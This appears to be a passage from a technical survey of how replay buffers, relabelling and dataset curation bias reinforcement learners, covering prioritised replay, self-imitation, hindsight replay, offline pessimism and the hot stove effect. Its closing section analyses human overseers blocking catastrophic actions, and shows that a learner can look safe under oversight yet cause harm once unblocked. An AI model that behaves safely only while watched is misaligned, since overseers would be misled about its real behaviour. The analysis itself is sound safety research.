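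The method still leaves some bias because it clips each answer's weight at 8. It can also reintroduce a milder length bias between batches, because long answers have more variable weights and a batch with many of them tends to get a smaller step. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) addresses the clipping by choosing the caps that minimize a bound on the bias for a given limit on the weights' second moment.

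## What a replay buffer keeps and repeats

Learners with a replay buffer store old data so that they can train on it many times, whereas asynchronous systems use old data because waiting for new data is slow. The deep Q-network (DQN), a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, learned Atari games with a replay buffer. It kept its last million transitions and trained on 32 of them after every four new ones, so it used each transition about eight times on average.

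A replay buffer evicts some experience when it is full and draws some of the rest for each update. DQN evicts the oldest transition and draws at random. *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control* (de Bruin, Kober and colleagues, 2018) points out that the two choices need different criteria. The buffer should draw transitions that teach the learner something now, but what it should evict depends on what the learner will need later. A bad draw wastes one update, whereas the learner can't recover an evicted transition.

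### When uneven drawing does no harm

In tabular one-step Q-learning, sampling some state-action pairs more often than others doesn't change the values learned, as long as every pair keeps being sampled and its outcomes appear in their true proportions. Sampling one pair a hundred times as often as another makes its estimate converge sooner but doesn't change the value it converges to. A sampling rule that favours transitions that turned out well distorts the proportions of outcomes, just as deleting episodes can.

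Drawing experiences unevenly also does harm if the learner can't represent every value separately. Suppose a network can't tell two rooms apart, and opening the door gives a reward of 1 in the first room and 0 in the second. Its single estimate for opening the door settles at the first room's share of the draws. With equal draws that is 0.5, but if three quarters of the draws come from the second room, it is 0.25. If staying put gives a reward of 0.4 in both rooms, the uneven draws switch the learner's choice from opening the door to staying put, even though no rule selected experiences by their outcomes.

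### Drawing the surprising transitions more often

In *Prioritized Experience Replay*, Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) wanted to avoid wasting updates on transitions the learner already predicts well. They illustrated the problem with a chain of n states in which one wrong move ends the episode and only the far end gives a reward. Random play reaches the reward once in 2ⁿ attempts, so nearly all the transitions in the buffer come from similar failures. Replaying transitions in an ideal order made learning exponentially faster than drawing them at random.

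The ideal order isn't available in practice, so they use the size of the prediction error, δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), as a guide. Transition i has priority pᵢ = |δᵢ| + ε, where ε is a small constant that keeps every transition in play, and the buffer draws it with probability

P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α

With α = 0, all draws are equally likely. DQN with this rule beat ordinary DQN on 41 of 49 Atari games.

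The error depends on the reward and the next state, so this is selection by outcome. Schaul and colleagues acknowledge that it changes the values on which the estimates converge, even for a fixed policy. They correct it with an importance weight that multiplies each update:

wᵢ = [1 / (N P(i))]^β

N is the number of stored transitions, and β = 1 gives full correction. The proportional version starts β at 0.4 and raises it to 1 by the end of training, on the hypothesis that a small bias matters little while the policy and targets are still changing.

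### A mean of 1 that becomes 2.5

Suppose an action pays 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 1. The buffer holds these outcomes in the right proportions, but the learner draws them in proportion to the size of the error and makes no correction. If the estimate is q, a payoff of 10 has an error of 10 − q and a payoff of 0 has an error of size q. The error counts twice, once in how often the learner draws the transition and once in how far each update moves the estimate. The upward and downward pulls balance when

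0.1 (10 − q)² = 0.9 q²

Taking square roots gives 10 − q = 3q, so q = 2.5. At this estimate, the rare payoff makes up a quarter of the draws but a tenth of the buffer. A learner with a safe alternative worth 2 would choose the gamble, even though its true value is 1. If the rare outcome were a loss of 10 instead, the estimate would be −2.5 and the learner would be too cautious.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, show that any uneven drawing rule has the same average effect as uniform drawing with a different loss function. With squared error, prioritised replay acts like uniform replay that minimises

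|δ|^(2 + α − αβ)

A power of 2 gives the mean. Higher powers give more influence to outliers. The table applies this to the example.

| Loss and drawing rule | Equivalent power | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, uniform draws or β = 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Squared error, α = 0.6, β = 0.4 | 2.36 | 1.66 |
| Squared error, α = 1, β = 0 | 3 | 2.50 |
| Absolute error, α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 1.00 |

In the last row, every update moves the estimate by the same amount, so the error counts only once and the bias disappears without importance weights. Fujimoto and colleagues argue that the pull toward outliers explains why prioritised replay has done poorly with robot-control algorithms that use squared error.

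Their own method uses squared error for errors below 1 and absolute error above that, and samples all experiences with errors below 1 equally often. The equivalent power never exceeds 2, which removes the pull toward outliers. Some bias remains because absolute error shifts the estimate toward the median, which is 0 here. With α = 0.6, the estimate would be about 0.43.

On Humanoid, the hardest of five simulated control tasks, a standard algorithm scored 6,437. Adding prioritised replay lowered the score to 5,629, while a new method from Fujimoto and colleagues raised it to 7,856. Uniform sampling with an equivalent loss scored 8,266, and these last two versions did not differ meaningfully on any of the five tasks. The gain on the control tasks came from the loss, so choosing which transitions to replay added little. The choice did matter on Atari, where the new method beat prioritised replay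 in nine of ten games, but uniform sampling with the equivalent loss did worse than prioritised replay in six. Fujimoto and colleagues find this unsurprising because some of the games have sparse rewards or need longer planning.

Other results also give reason not to use prioritised replay by default. De Bruin and colleagues found that it performed clearly better than uniform sampling from recent episodes on one control task and clearly worse on another that looked very similar. In *The Effects of Memory Replay in Reinforcement Learning*, Liu (2017) identified conditions under which prioritised replay slows learning even in a very simple setting.

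*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the method to language models, building on the same formula for drawing transitions and the same correction. Staleness is a particular problem for priorities because a buffer normally updates a transition's priority only when it draws that transition. An old priority therefore records how surprising an attempt was to an earlier version of the model.

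### Replaying only what went better than expected

Self-imitation learning selects by outcome on purpose. In the method of Oh, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Imitation Learning*, the learner stores its past actions with the returns that followed, and trains on a stored action only if its return R exceeded the current value estimate. Writing (x)₊ for x when it is positive and 0 otherwise, the two losses are

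policy: −log π(a | s) (R − V(s))₊

value: ½ [(R − V(s))₊]²

The learner alternates these updates with ordinary policy-gradient updates on fresh data. The justification is that in a deterministic world, the learner can repeat any return R it has already earned. The best achievable value must therefore be at least R, so raising a lower estimate toward R is safe.

When returns depend on chance, a single high return does not guarantee that an action's average return is high. For the action that returns 10 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, the value loss alone would raise the estimate to 10, because returns of 0 never lower it. If ordinary updates with equal weight also pull the estimate toward the average return of 1, it settles at about 1.82, where (1 − V) + 0.1(10 − V) = 0.

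The policy can go wrong even if the value estimate is exact. Suppose the learner can also choose a safe action that always pays 2, and that it gambles with probability p, so V = 2 − p. An ordinary policy gradient favours the safe action by 1, the difference between the two averages. Imitation favours the gamble by

0.1(10 − V) − (2 − V) = 0.8 − 0.9p

With one imitation update per ordinary update, the learner still settles on the safe action. With four, the two kinds of update balance at p = 0.61, assuming the updates are equal in size and the buffer matches the current policy. The learner then earns an average reward of 1.39, when it could earn 2.

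Oh and colleagues used four imitation updates per ordinary one on Atari, and the median score across 49 games rose from 96 to 139 percent of human performance. The method helps most when a reward is rare but repeatable. In Montezuma's Revenge, the ordinary learner often picked up a key by accident without learning to do it reliably. The self-imitating learner repeated the success, which let it explore further and open a door.

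It also got stuck on some games. On Star Gunner, the score fell from about 57,000 to 31,000. In a small grid with two nearby apples and a distant treasure, it learned to collect only the apples. It solved the grid task when given a bonus for visiting rarely seen states, and fewer or weaker imitation updates late in training fixed the problem on the Atari games where it had got stuck.

*Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) reports a similar problem in language-model agents, whose behaviour loses variety too quickly under self-imitation. Its remedy is a schedule that balances imitation against an exploration bonus. However, *Self-Imitation Learning via Generalized Lower Bound Q-learning* (2020) notes that an upward bias can be useful when rewards are sparse, because it encourages exploration.

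None of these adjustments separates skill from luck. Oh and colleagues also tested a version with importance weights, which reached a median of only 47 percent. These weights correct for changes in the policy since the learner acted, but they don't correct for luck in the return. To remove the luck, the learner has to average in the losing runs, as the repairs for return conditioning do.

### Turning failures into successes

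Hindsight experience replay keeps failed attempts and changes the goal they are judged against. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for a robot arm that had to push, slide or pick up objects and received a reward only for completing the task. If the arm pushes a block to the wrong place, the learner can still treat the run as a successful attempt to push it there.

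In the usual version of hindsight experience replay, the learner keeps the original goal of each sampled transition with probability 1/(k + 1), where k is typically 4 or 8, and otherwise replaces it with a state reached later in the same run. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) proves that this introduces no bias in a deterministic world where every goal is reachable from every starting state.

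When outcomes are random, relabelling credits an action for wherever it happened to lead. Blier and Ollivier add an action that sends the learner to a random state and freezes it there. Relabelling counts this as a success wherever the learner lands. They prove that the method overestimates the action's value for every goal, and in their experiment the learner came to choose that action every time.

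*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as survivorship bias. In one of its tasks, a robot can take a safe detour or a shortcut through a square that stops it 75 percent of the time. A stopped run never reaches the goal, so relabelling never pairs that run with that goal.

A calculation shows the size of the effect. Take k = 4, so a fifth of the draws keep the original goal. Suppose every run aims for the same goal through the shortcut, and half of the relabelled draws from successful runs happen to name that goal. Among all draws that name it, the apparent chance of getting through is

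(0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5

The true chance is 0.25, so the shortcut looks twice as reliable as it is. In a continuous space, a relabelled goal almost never matches the original exactly. Schramm and colleagues show that a perfectly flexible learner that tracks both goals would then be unbiased on the original one. But a real network generalises from nearby goals, so it picks up their bias.

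Their correction weights each transition by

W = f(g | s, a) / [α f(g | s, a) + (1 − α) f(g | s′)]

Here f is the estimated probability that relabelling will pick goal g, given either the state and action or the next state. A fraction α of the replacement goals are drawn uniformly from all goals. These draws are essential because only they can pair the goal with the accident. In the shortcut example with α = 0.01, getting through makes the goal four times as likely, so its transition gets a weight of about 0.25, while a stopped run gets a weight of 100.

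Weights that large make training noisy, so the method clips them. Schramm and colleagues found that it worked best when weights were clipped to between roughly 0.77 and 1.3. In the shortcut example, clipping this tightly would leave most of the bias in the relabelled data, although they report that looser clipping causes negligible bias in most of their environments.

The correction still helped in practice. With it, a simulated robot throwing a ball with a 50 percent chance of wind hit its target 75 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent with ordinary hindsight replay. In a driving task, an agent trained with ordinary hindsight replay learned to run a red light, while one trained with the corrected version waited. On a physical robot whose short route was sometimes blocked, the corrected version succeeded in six of ten trials, compared with four of ten for the ordinary version. The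 correction needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update.

Blier and Ollivier's alternative calculates the contribution of very rare rewards directly instead of relabeling. This removes the bias but makes the updates noisier. Schramm and colleagues argue that an earlier correction, Bias-Corrected HER, relies on a mistaken proof. The proof assumes that knowing the replacement goal doesn't change the probability of each next state, but the learner picks that goal based on what happened next.

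### Forgetting disasters

Evicting the oldest experience can bias a replay buffer, even though the rule ignores rewards and outcomes. The buffer keeps only what the learner has done recently, and a competent learner has few recent disasters, so the buffer holds few examples of them.

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) describe a cycle in which a DQN has some disasters, learns to avoid them and stops producing new examples. The old examples leave the buffer, and further training changes the network with nothing to keep its value estimates for the disastrous states low. Eventually the policy drifts back towards those states and the disasters happen again. A learner that stores its values in a table doesn't have this problem, because updating one entry doesn't change the others.

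Their simplest test is a game called Adventure Seeker. A player on a hill moves left or right, with random noise, and earns more the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes past the top. A good policy climbs when low and retreats near the edge. The DQN learned this quickly, but with further training it came to always move toward the edge. On Cart-Pole, where the learner balances a pole on a moving cart, the DQN eventually failed at a constant rate.

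A larger buffer only delays the problem. Suppose 100 disasters occur early in training and the buffer keeps every transition. After 100 million steps, disasters make up one transition in a million, so with batches of 32 the learner trains on a disaster about once every 31,000 updates. Lipton and colleagues make the same point about sampling uniformly from all past experience.

Their remedy keeps separate stores of danger states (those shortly before a disaster) and safe states. A second network trains on equal numbers of each to predict whether a disaster is near, and the learner subtracts a penalty proportional to that prediction from its Q-learning target. On Adventure Seeker, every learner with this penalty stopped falling within 14 episodes. On Cart-Pole, learners with the penalty also did far better than an ordinary DQN, but the danger zone had to cover the last 20 steps because a five-step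 warning came too late to keep the pole from falling.

The results on Atari games, where each lost life counted as a disaster, were less uniform. The penalty improved both score and safety on Asteroids. On Seaquest it raised the score but left the rate of lost lives about the same. On Freeway, an ordinary DQN earned nothing in the time allowed. The learner with the penalty succeeded, but it may have done so only because the penalty gave it more frequent feedback.

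In the toy tasks, Lipton and colleagues drew disasters from the replay buffer more often and found no improvement over the ordinary DQN. Keeping the right examples may therefore be necessary but not sufficient.

A learner can keep attempting catastrophic actions even without a replay buffer. *Trial without Error* (2017) trained an Atari agent with A3C, a policy-gradient method that learns from fresh experience, while an overseer blocked catastrophic actions. In Pong, the agent kept attempting them about once every hundred episodes. The attempts became less frequent only when the researchers set the learning rate to zero.

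### Choosing what to keep

In *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning* (Isele and Cosgun, 2018), a simulated car learned five kinds of road crossing in sequence, with 10,000 experiences of each. When its buffer held only the latest 1,000 experiences, the car lost earlier skills as it learned new ones. Isele and Cosgun then added a long-term memory alongside a small buffer of recent experience, and compared four rules for choosing what to keep long-term.

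| What the long-term memory keeps | Result on earlier crossings |
|---|---|
| Largest prediction errors | Forgot them |
| Largest returns, positive or negative | Forgot them |
| A random sample of everything so far | Retained them |
| States spread as widely as possible | Retained them |

The random sample gives each experience a random number on arrival and keeps those with the highest numbers. After t experiences, each has a B/t chance of being in a memory of size B. This rule doesn't depend on any property of the experience, and it performed best on the crossings and on a separate grid task.

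Using prediction error to choose which experiences to keep worked badly here, though it is often a useful guide for choosing which stored experiences to replay. Isele and Cosgun suggest that surprising experiences reflect what the network hasn't learned, so they are poor examples for preserving what it has learned. However, keeping surprising examples worked fairly well in a handwritten digit recognition task.

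A random sample also preserves any imbalance in the training. The car practised right turns for 2,000 steps and then a six-lane crossing for 25,000, so only about 7 percent of a random sample would come from right turns. The memory that spread its examples widely kept more of the right turns, and the car retained that skill better. For the same reason, a deliberately unrepresentative memory may be better for rare disasters.

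The evidence on buffer size is mixed. *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay* (2017) found that both small and large buffers can seriously hurt learning, and Liu reached a similar conclusion from a mathematical model. Pardo and colleagues traced one case of harm from large buffers to mishandled time limits.

*Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) studied a buffer's capacity separately from the age of the oldest policy that contributed data to it. The two usually rise together, but a learner can fill a larger buffer with equally recent data by acting more between updates. In tests with Rainbow on 14 Atari games, raising capacity from one million to ten million transitions at the standard age improved the median score by 18 percent. Fresher data generally helped too. With capacity held at one million, letting the data become ten times as old lowered the median score by 57 percent.

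*Endpoint Replay* (2026) concerns compressing the buffer of recent experience. For language models, the rule mentioned earlier that drops attempts more than ten training steps old limits the mismatch between stored attempts and the current policy. But if a model stops making a certain mistake, that rule also removes every example of it within ten steps.

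## Gaps in the data: curated datasets and avoided actions

A neural network returns a value estimate for every action, including actions missing from its data. If the learner can still act, an estimate that is too high tends to get corrected, because the learner tries the action and receives less reward than predicted. An estimate that is too low can last indefinitely, because the learner avoids the action. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has a fixed dataset and can't try actions, so nothing corrects either error, and its policy tends to favor actions whose values are overestimated.

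Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, compares the offline learner to an econometrician, since both work from a fixed log and can't change the decisions that generated it. The offline learner, however, must produce a policy.

### Overestimating what nobody tried

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls the problem *extrapolation error*. Q-learning's target takes the maximum over every action available in the next state, whether or not the dataset contains it.

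Suppose the next state has ten possible actions, all worth 0.5, and the dataset contains only one of them. The network has learned 0.5 for that action. Its guesses for the other nine are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of these guesses will average about 0.80, so the maximum is 0.30 too high.

Bootstrapping then passes the error back to earlier states. If the guesses for untried actions rise along with the estimates for tried ones, and the same thing happens at every step, the total error reaches 0.3γ / (1 − γ), or about 30 when γ is 0.99.

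Fujimoto and colleagues showed how serious this problem is using a simulated robot, Hopper, and DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions. They trained two agents side by side with the same algorithm and stored data, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, an agent learned from a million transitions collected by an expert. It soon learned to choose actions the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged.

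*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar problem on Atari games. Existing algorithms trained on data from a single policy did worse than that policy and worse than a DQN that collected its own experience.

An engineer can create such a gap deliberately by deleting failures. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning on a fixed dataset finds the best policy for an altered world, in which any action missing from the data ends the run and gives a reward equal to the learner's initial estimate for that action. If an engineer deletes the corridor runs that left by the top exit, the dataset no longer includes moving up from S1, or any evidence against it. The learner then moves down from S1 and earns 0.81 if its estimates start at 0, but moves up and earns nothing if they start at 1.

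### Assuming the worst

Pessimistic methods give low values to whatever the data don't cover. The simplest method takes the maximum value in each state over only the actions that the dataset contains for that state. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic world with complete trajectories, this method does at least as well as the policy that collected the data, starting from any state in the dataset.

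With continuous actions, exact matches to the data are rare, so the BCQ algorithm trains a network to propose actions like those in the data and picks the best proposal. It clearly outperformed a demonstrator that acted at random 30 percent of the time and added noise to its other actions. On clean expert data, plain imitation did best.

Other methods subtract a penalty that shrinks as evidence accumulates. In a simple version,

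Q(s, a) ← r − c/√n(s, a) + γ × (average over next states of max Q(s′, a′))

where n(s, a) counts how often the action appears in that state. For a single choice with c = 1, an action that averaged 0.6 over 100 tries scores 0.5, and one that averaged 0.9 over four tries scores only 0.4. An action with no tries gets the lowest possible value.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) avoids counting. It adds a term to the usual loss at each recorded state:

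α [log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_data)]

Minimizing this term lowers the estimates of all actions, especially the highest ones, and raises the estimate of the recorded action. If the recorded action has an estimate of 0.5 and an untried one has 0.8, the term pushes the untried estimate down with a gradient of size 0.57α and the recorded one up with a gradient of the same size. The ordinary loss keeps the recorded action's estimate near its target, but the data provide no target for the untried action, so its estimate falls until the learner no longer prefers it.

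A pessimistic learner would therefore move down from S1 even after the engineer deleted the failures. It would also avoid an excellent action if that action were missing from the data.

Pessimism doesn't help if the filter deletes an action's bad outcomes and keeps its good ones. In Armstrong's example, suppose 1,000 runs took action a and the filter kept 500, all of which reached the safe state. With c = 1, the penalty for 500 tries is only 0.04, while a appears better than b by 0.17 when γ is 1. The learner still chooses a, because the penalty depends only on how much data there is, not on whether the data are one-sided. If the engineer had deleted only the steps inside the dangerous state, pessimism would have worked, because the learner would have assumed the worst about what happens there.

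### When filtering and imitating is enough

Imitation doesn't need estimates for missing actions. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) ranked episodes by return and imitated only the top 10, 25 or 40 percent of the data. On a standard scale where an expert scores 100, imitating all of a mediocre policy's data scored 77.3 on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot. Imitating the top quarter scored 80.9, and CQL scored 79.2. Chen and colleagues concluded that filtered imitation can match or beat offline reinforcement learning when data are plentiful. They noted that choosing the right percentage requires running the trained policies, which an offline learner can't do.

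Imitating all the data works badly when they mix good and bad behaviour. On the replay buffer of a partly trained agent, imitation scored 27.6 for Hopper and 36.9 for Walker, compared with 82.7 and 66.6 for the Decision Transformer. CQL's reported scores were 48.6 and 26.7, but these may understate what it can do, since Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) got 79.7 and 74.1 from CQL on the same two tasks in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

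Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, give conditions under which each approach should do better. (Behavioral cloning is another name for imitation.) Let C be the largest factor by which the best policy visits any state and action more often than the data do, so C = 1 means that the best policy produced the data. If no run can earn more than 1, then, leaving out constants and logarithms, the average shortfall from the best policy is at most

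imitation: (C − 1)H/2 + SH/N

offline reinforcement learning: √(CSH/N) + CSH/N

where S is the number of states, N is the number of recorded transitions and H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective length of the task. The table takes S and H to be 100.

| Data | Transitions | Limit for imitation | Limit for offline RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect expert (C = 1) | 1 million | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Slightly imperfect (C = 1.01) | 1 million | 0.51 | 0.11 |
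| Slightly imperfect (C = 1.01) | 100 million | 0.50 | 0.01 |

These are worst-case limits, so they don't predict which method will perform better on a particular task. They do show that more data can't remove the mistakes that imitation copies, whereas offline reinforcement learning can keep improving as data is added. Filtering out bad runs lowers C but also lowers N.

Kumar and colleagues expect offline reinforcement learning to have an advantage over imitation, even with near-expert data, if the starting states change after training or if only a few states are critical. For example, a robot can cross an open room by many routes but has to steer precisely through the doorway. A reinforcement learner can find out from rewards that most actions in the open part of the room are good enough, while an imitator tries to reproduce the expert's choice everywhere.

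On long tasks, noisy data can be better than expert data. If the data cover what the best policy does, the shortfall of offline reinforcement learning grows with √H, where H is the length of the task, compared with H for imitating an expert. Kumar and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm, using datasets of equal size. The noisy data included failed attempts by a scripted expert with added noise. The table gives success rates in percent.

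| Task | Imitation, expert data | CQL, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

A success filter would have deleted the failed attempts. The results average only three training runs, but the gaps are very large. The advantage over imitation on expert data is less certain, since it depended on tuning and didn't appear everywhere. On human demonstrations of opening a door, imitation succeeded 86.3 percent of the time, compared with 79.1 percent for tuned CQL.

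Weighting is a compromise between keeping everything and keeping only the best, because bad runs remain in the data as evidence but are drawn less often. Many offline methods penalize departures from the behaviour in the data, so a dataset of mostly bad runs limits how much they can improve on it. *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (Hong et al., 2023) draws high-return runs more often and leaves the offline algorithm unchanged. For example, if 5 percent of runs have a return of 0.9 and the rest have a return of 0.1, the average is 0.14. Drawing the good runs 19 times as often raises the average to 0.5, so the penalty now keeps the learner close to a much better policy.

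Their theory assumes that chance affects only the starting state, because otherwise high returns may reflect luck. They found that the method could still work in random environments, and that it helped CQL and two other algorithms learn much better policies from mixed datasets.

*RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) trains a model to estimate how many seconds a robot is from finishing its task. On real robots, using these estimates to remove low-quality segments from demonstrations raised the success rate of imitation learning from 35.0 to 42.5 percent. Using the estimates as rewards raised the success rate of offline reinforcement learning to 82.5 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for the strongest alternative. The two results come from different experiments, so they don't show that one approach is better than the other.

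### Good behaviour from the wrong reward

Li and colleagues found that the choice of data can matter more than the reward. They replaced the rewards in standard offline datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true reward multiplied by −1. The table gives scores for ATAC, a strongly pessimistic algorithm, averaged over ten training runs. The true reward favours moving forward fast and, for Hopper and Walker, also staying upright.

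| Dataset | Imitation | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mediocre policy | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, random policy | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, replay buffer | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, mediocre policy | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, mediocre policy | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
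| HalfCheetah, mediocre and expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the mediocre Hopper data, training with any of the wrong rewards produced a better policy than training with the right one. Episodes in the data lasted 457 steps on average before the robot fell or reached the 1,000-step limit. After training with any of the wrong rewards, the robot stayed up for nearly all 1,000 steps, although none of those rewards favoured staying up.

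The explanation is pessimism combined with a bias in the data. Hopper's episodes end when it falls, and Li and colleagues removed the transitions in which it fell before training on the wrong rewards. The data therefore don't cover what happens when the robot falls, and a pessimistic learner assumes the worst about what the data don't cover. A robot that hops steadily can keep returning to states the data cover indefinitely.

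Suppose the negated reward is −1 per step, γ is 0.99, and the learner values anything outside the data at −200. Staying up forever is worth −100. Falling after 20 steps is worth

−18.2 + 0.99²⁰ × (−200) ≈ −182

so the learner prefers to stay up, even though every step costs it a point. If the falls had stayed in the data as ordinary endings, falling would have been worth only −18.2, and the learner would have preferred to fall.

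Staying upright also happens to be most of what the designers wanted. In the mediocre Hopper data, an episode's score is almost proportional to its length. Imitation doesn't benefit in the same way, because it copies each recorded action whether or not it leads to a fall.

Li and colleagues call this preference for staying within the data a *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves the problem of maximizing the recorded reward, whatever it is, without ever leaving the data. If every policy that solves this problem is also good by the true reward, the learner will do well even when the recorded reward is wrong. The proof assumes that the data cover what the best policy does. It also explains why expert data work with almost any reward, since the learner can stay within them only by acting like the expert.

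The way a dataset marks the end of an episode can have the same effect as a reward. In robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, Li and colleagues recorded success as a final state in which the robot could remain forever, and cut off failed attempts at 500 steps. Only success then lets the robot stay within the data indefinitely. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82 percent of the time with the true reward and 92 percent with the negated one, compared with 58 percent for imitation. In the original version of the benchmark, every episode lasts 500 steps whether or not it succeeds, and Li and colleagues say the data then generally lack this bias.

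### Where the wrong rewards fail

HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps because falling doesn't end them, so a learner can stay within the data equally well whether it runs well or badly. Training with the wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation, and it did much worse on the mixed HalfCheetah data. Replay buffers cause a similar problem because they contain many ways of staying up, including slow ones, and the learner needs the true reward to choose among them. More varied data can therefore make a learner more dependent on a correct reward.

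Removing the falls accounts for some of the apparent advantage of wrong rewards. On the random-policy Hopper data, ATAC's score with the true reward rose from 5.6 to 18.8 when Li and colleagues removed the falls there too, close to the 22.6 it got with zero reward. But CQL's score with the true reward on the mediocre Walker data dropped from 81.4 to 2.1 after the same change, possibly because training became unstable without recorded endings. CQL also scored 2.0 with zero reward, so we can't attribute the low score to the reward.

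Although these agents were trained on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues used the right reward to tune every algorithm except the Decision Transformer. They chose the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and each wrong reward by running candidate policies and comparing their true scores, then trained new agents with the chosen settings. A developer with no usable measure of success couldn't tune the method this way.

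The survival instinct suggests that deleting unsafe steps and training a pessimistic learner on the rest could be a simple approach to safety. ATAC trained this way stayed within the cost limit in nine of 16 simulated driving and navigation tasks, compared with seven for the best specialized method on each task. But in tasks that involved moving in a circle, its costs were about three to six times the limit.

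An engineer who curates a dataset for a pessimistic learner therefore helps set its goal, and the resulting bias can work against the designers' intentions. Li and colleagues warn that if the data reflect social prejudice, changing the rewards may not remove that prejudice.

### The hot stove effect

A learner that collects its own data also creates gaps, because it stops trying whatever has gone badly. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), Jerker Denrell and James March called this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either.

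Suppose an action's payoff follows a standard normal distribution, so its true average is 0. A learner tries it once, tries it again only if the first payoff was positive, and then averages what it has seen. Half the time, it stops after one negative payoff, which averages −0.80. The other half of the time, the first payoff averages +0.80 and the second averages 0, so the estimate averages +0.40. The expected estimate is

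½ × (−0.80) + ½ × (+0.40) = −0.20

The estimates are biased even though every payoff is recorded and each draw is fair, because only learners with a lucky first draw go on to draw again. On average, the second draw pulls their estimates back toward 0, while the unlucky learners' estimates stay low. If many such learners pooled all their draws, the pooled average would approach 0. Averaging their separate estimates gives −0.20, because an unlucky learner's single draw counts as much as a lucky learner's two.

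The effect on behaviour is also lopsided. Suppose a learner can always fall back on an option worth exactly 0, and drops a new action as soon as its average payoff is negative. If the action is worth 0.2 and its payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, 42 percent of learners will drop it after one try, even though it is better than the fallback. If the standard deviation is only 0.1, just 2 percent will. A learner that follows its averages can therefore look risk-averse. The opposite mistake, keeping an action worth −0.2, doesn't last, because further tries eventually bring its average below 0.

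*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias and How to Correct for It* (Nie et al., 2018) proves that sample averages are biased downward under natural conditions, the main one being that options that look better get more trials. So when a medical trial gives more patients the treatments that look promising, the observed averages tend to understate each treatment's effect.

In *Are Sample Means in Multi-Armed Bandits Positively or Negatively Biased?*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) explain when the bias changes sign. Sampling an option more often because it looks good biases its average downward. Stopping an experiment because the results look good, or choosing which option to report because it looks best, biases the average upward. If the learner instead stops after a positive first payoff and draws again after a negative one, its expected estimate is +0.20. If it tries two such actions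 once each and reports the better result, the expected estimate is +0.56.

Extrapolation error comes from the same kind of choice, since the maximum in Q-learning selects the highest estimate. A learner that can act will test that estimate, which removes much of the upward bias but leaves the underestimates of actions it has abandoned. The usual remedy is to keep trying every action occasionally, but this is unacceptable when an action is dangerous.

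### Blocked actions that leave no record

A human can let a learner explore by blocking its dangerous actions before they take effect. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders and colleagues had an overseer replace each catastrophic action with a safe one and penalize the learner. What the learner learns from the attempt depends on how the log records it.

Suppose the safe action is worth 0.5 and the dangerous one would be disastrous, but the learner initially estimates the dangerous action's value at 0.6. The overseer blocks every attempt to take it.

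| What the log records | Learned value of the dangerous action | What the learner tries to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | Keeps attempting it |
| The safe action and its reward | 0.6 | Keeps attempting it |
| The dangerous action and the safe action's reward | 0.5 | Treats the two as equally good |
| The dangerous action and a penalty of −1 | −1 | Avoids it |

If the log omits blocked attempts, the learner never finds out that the action is dangerous. Its behaviour looks safe while the overseer is present, but the first unblocked attempt will cause the harm the overseer was preventing. Recording the dangerous action with the safe action's reward is arguably worse, because the log then contains false evidence that the action is harmless. A pessimistic offline learner would avoid the dangerous action if it were missing from the log, but the false record would mislead that learner too.

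A penalty gives the learner evidence, but a neural network may need to keep seeing it, as the Pong agent's continued attempts suggest.

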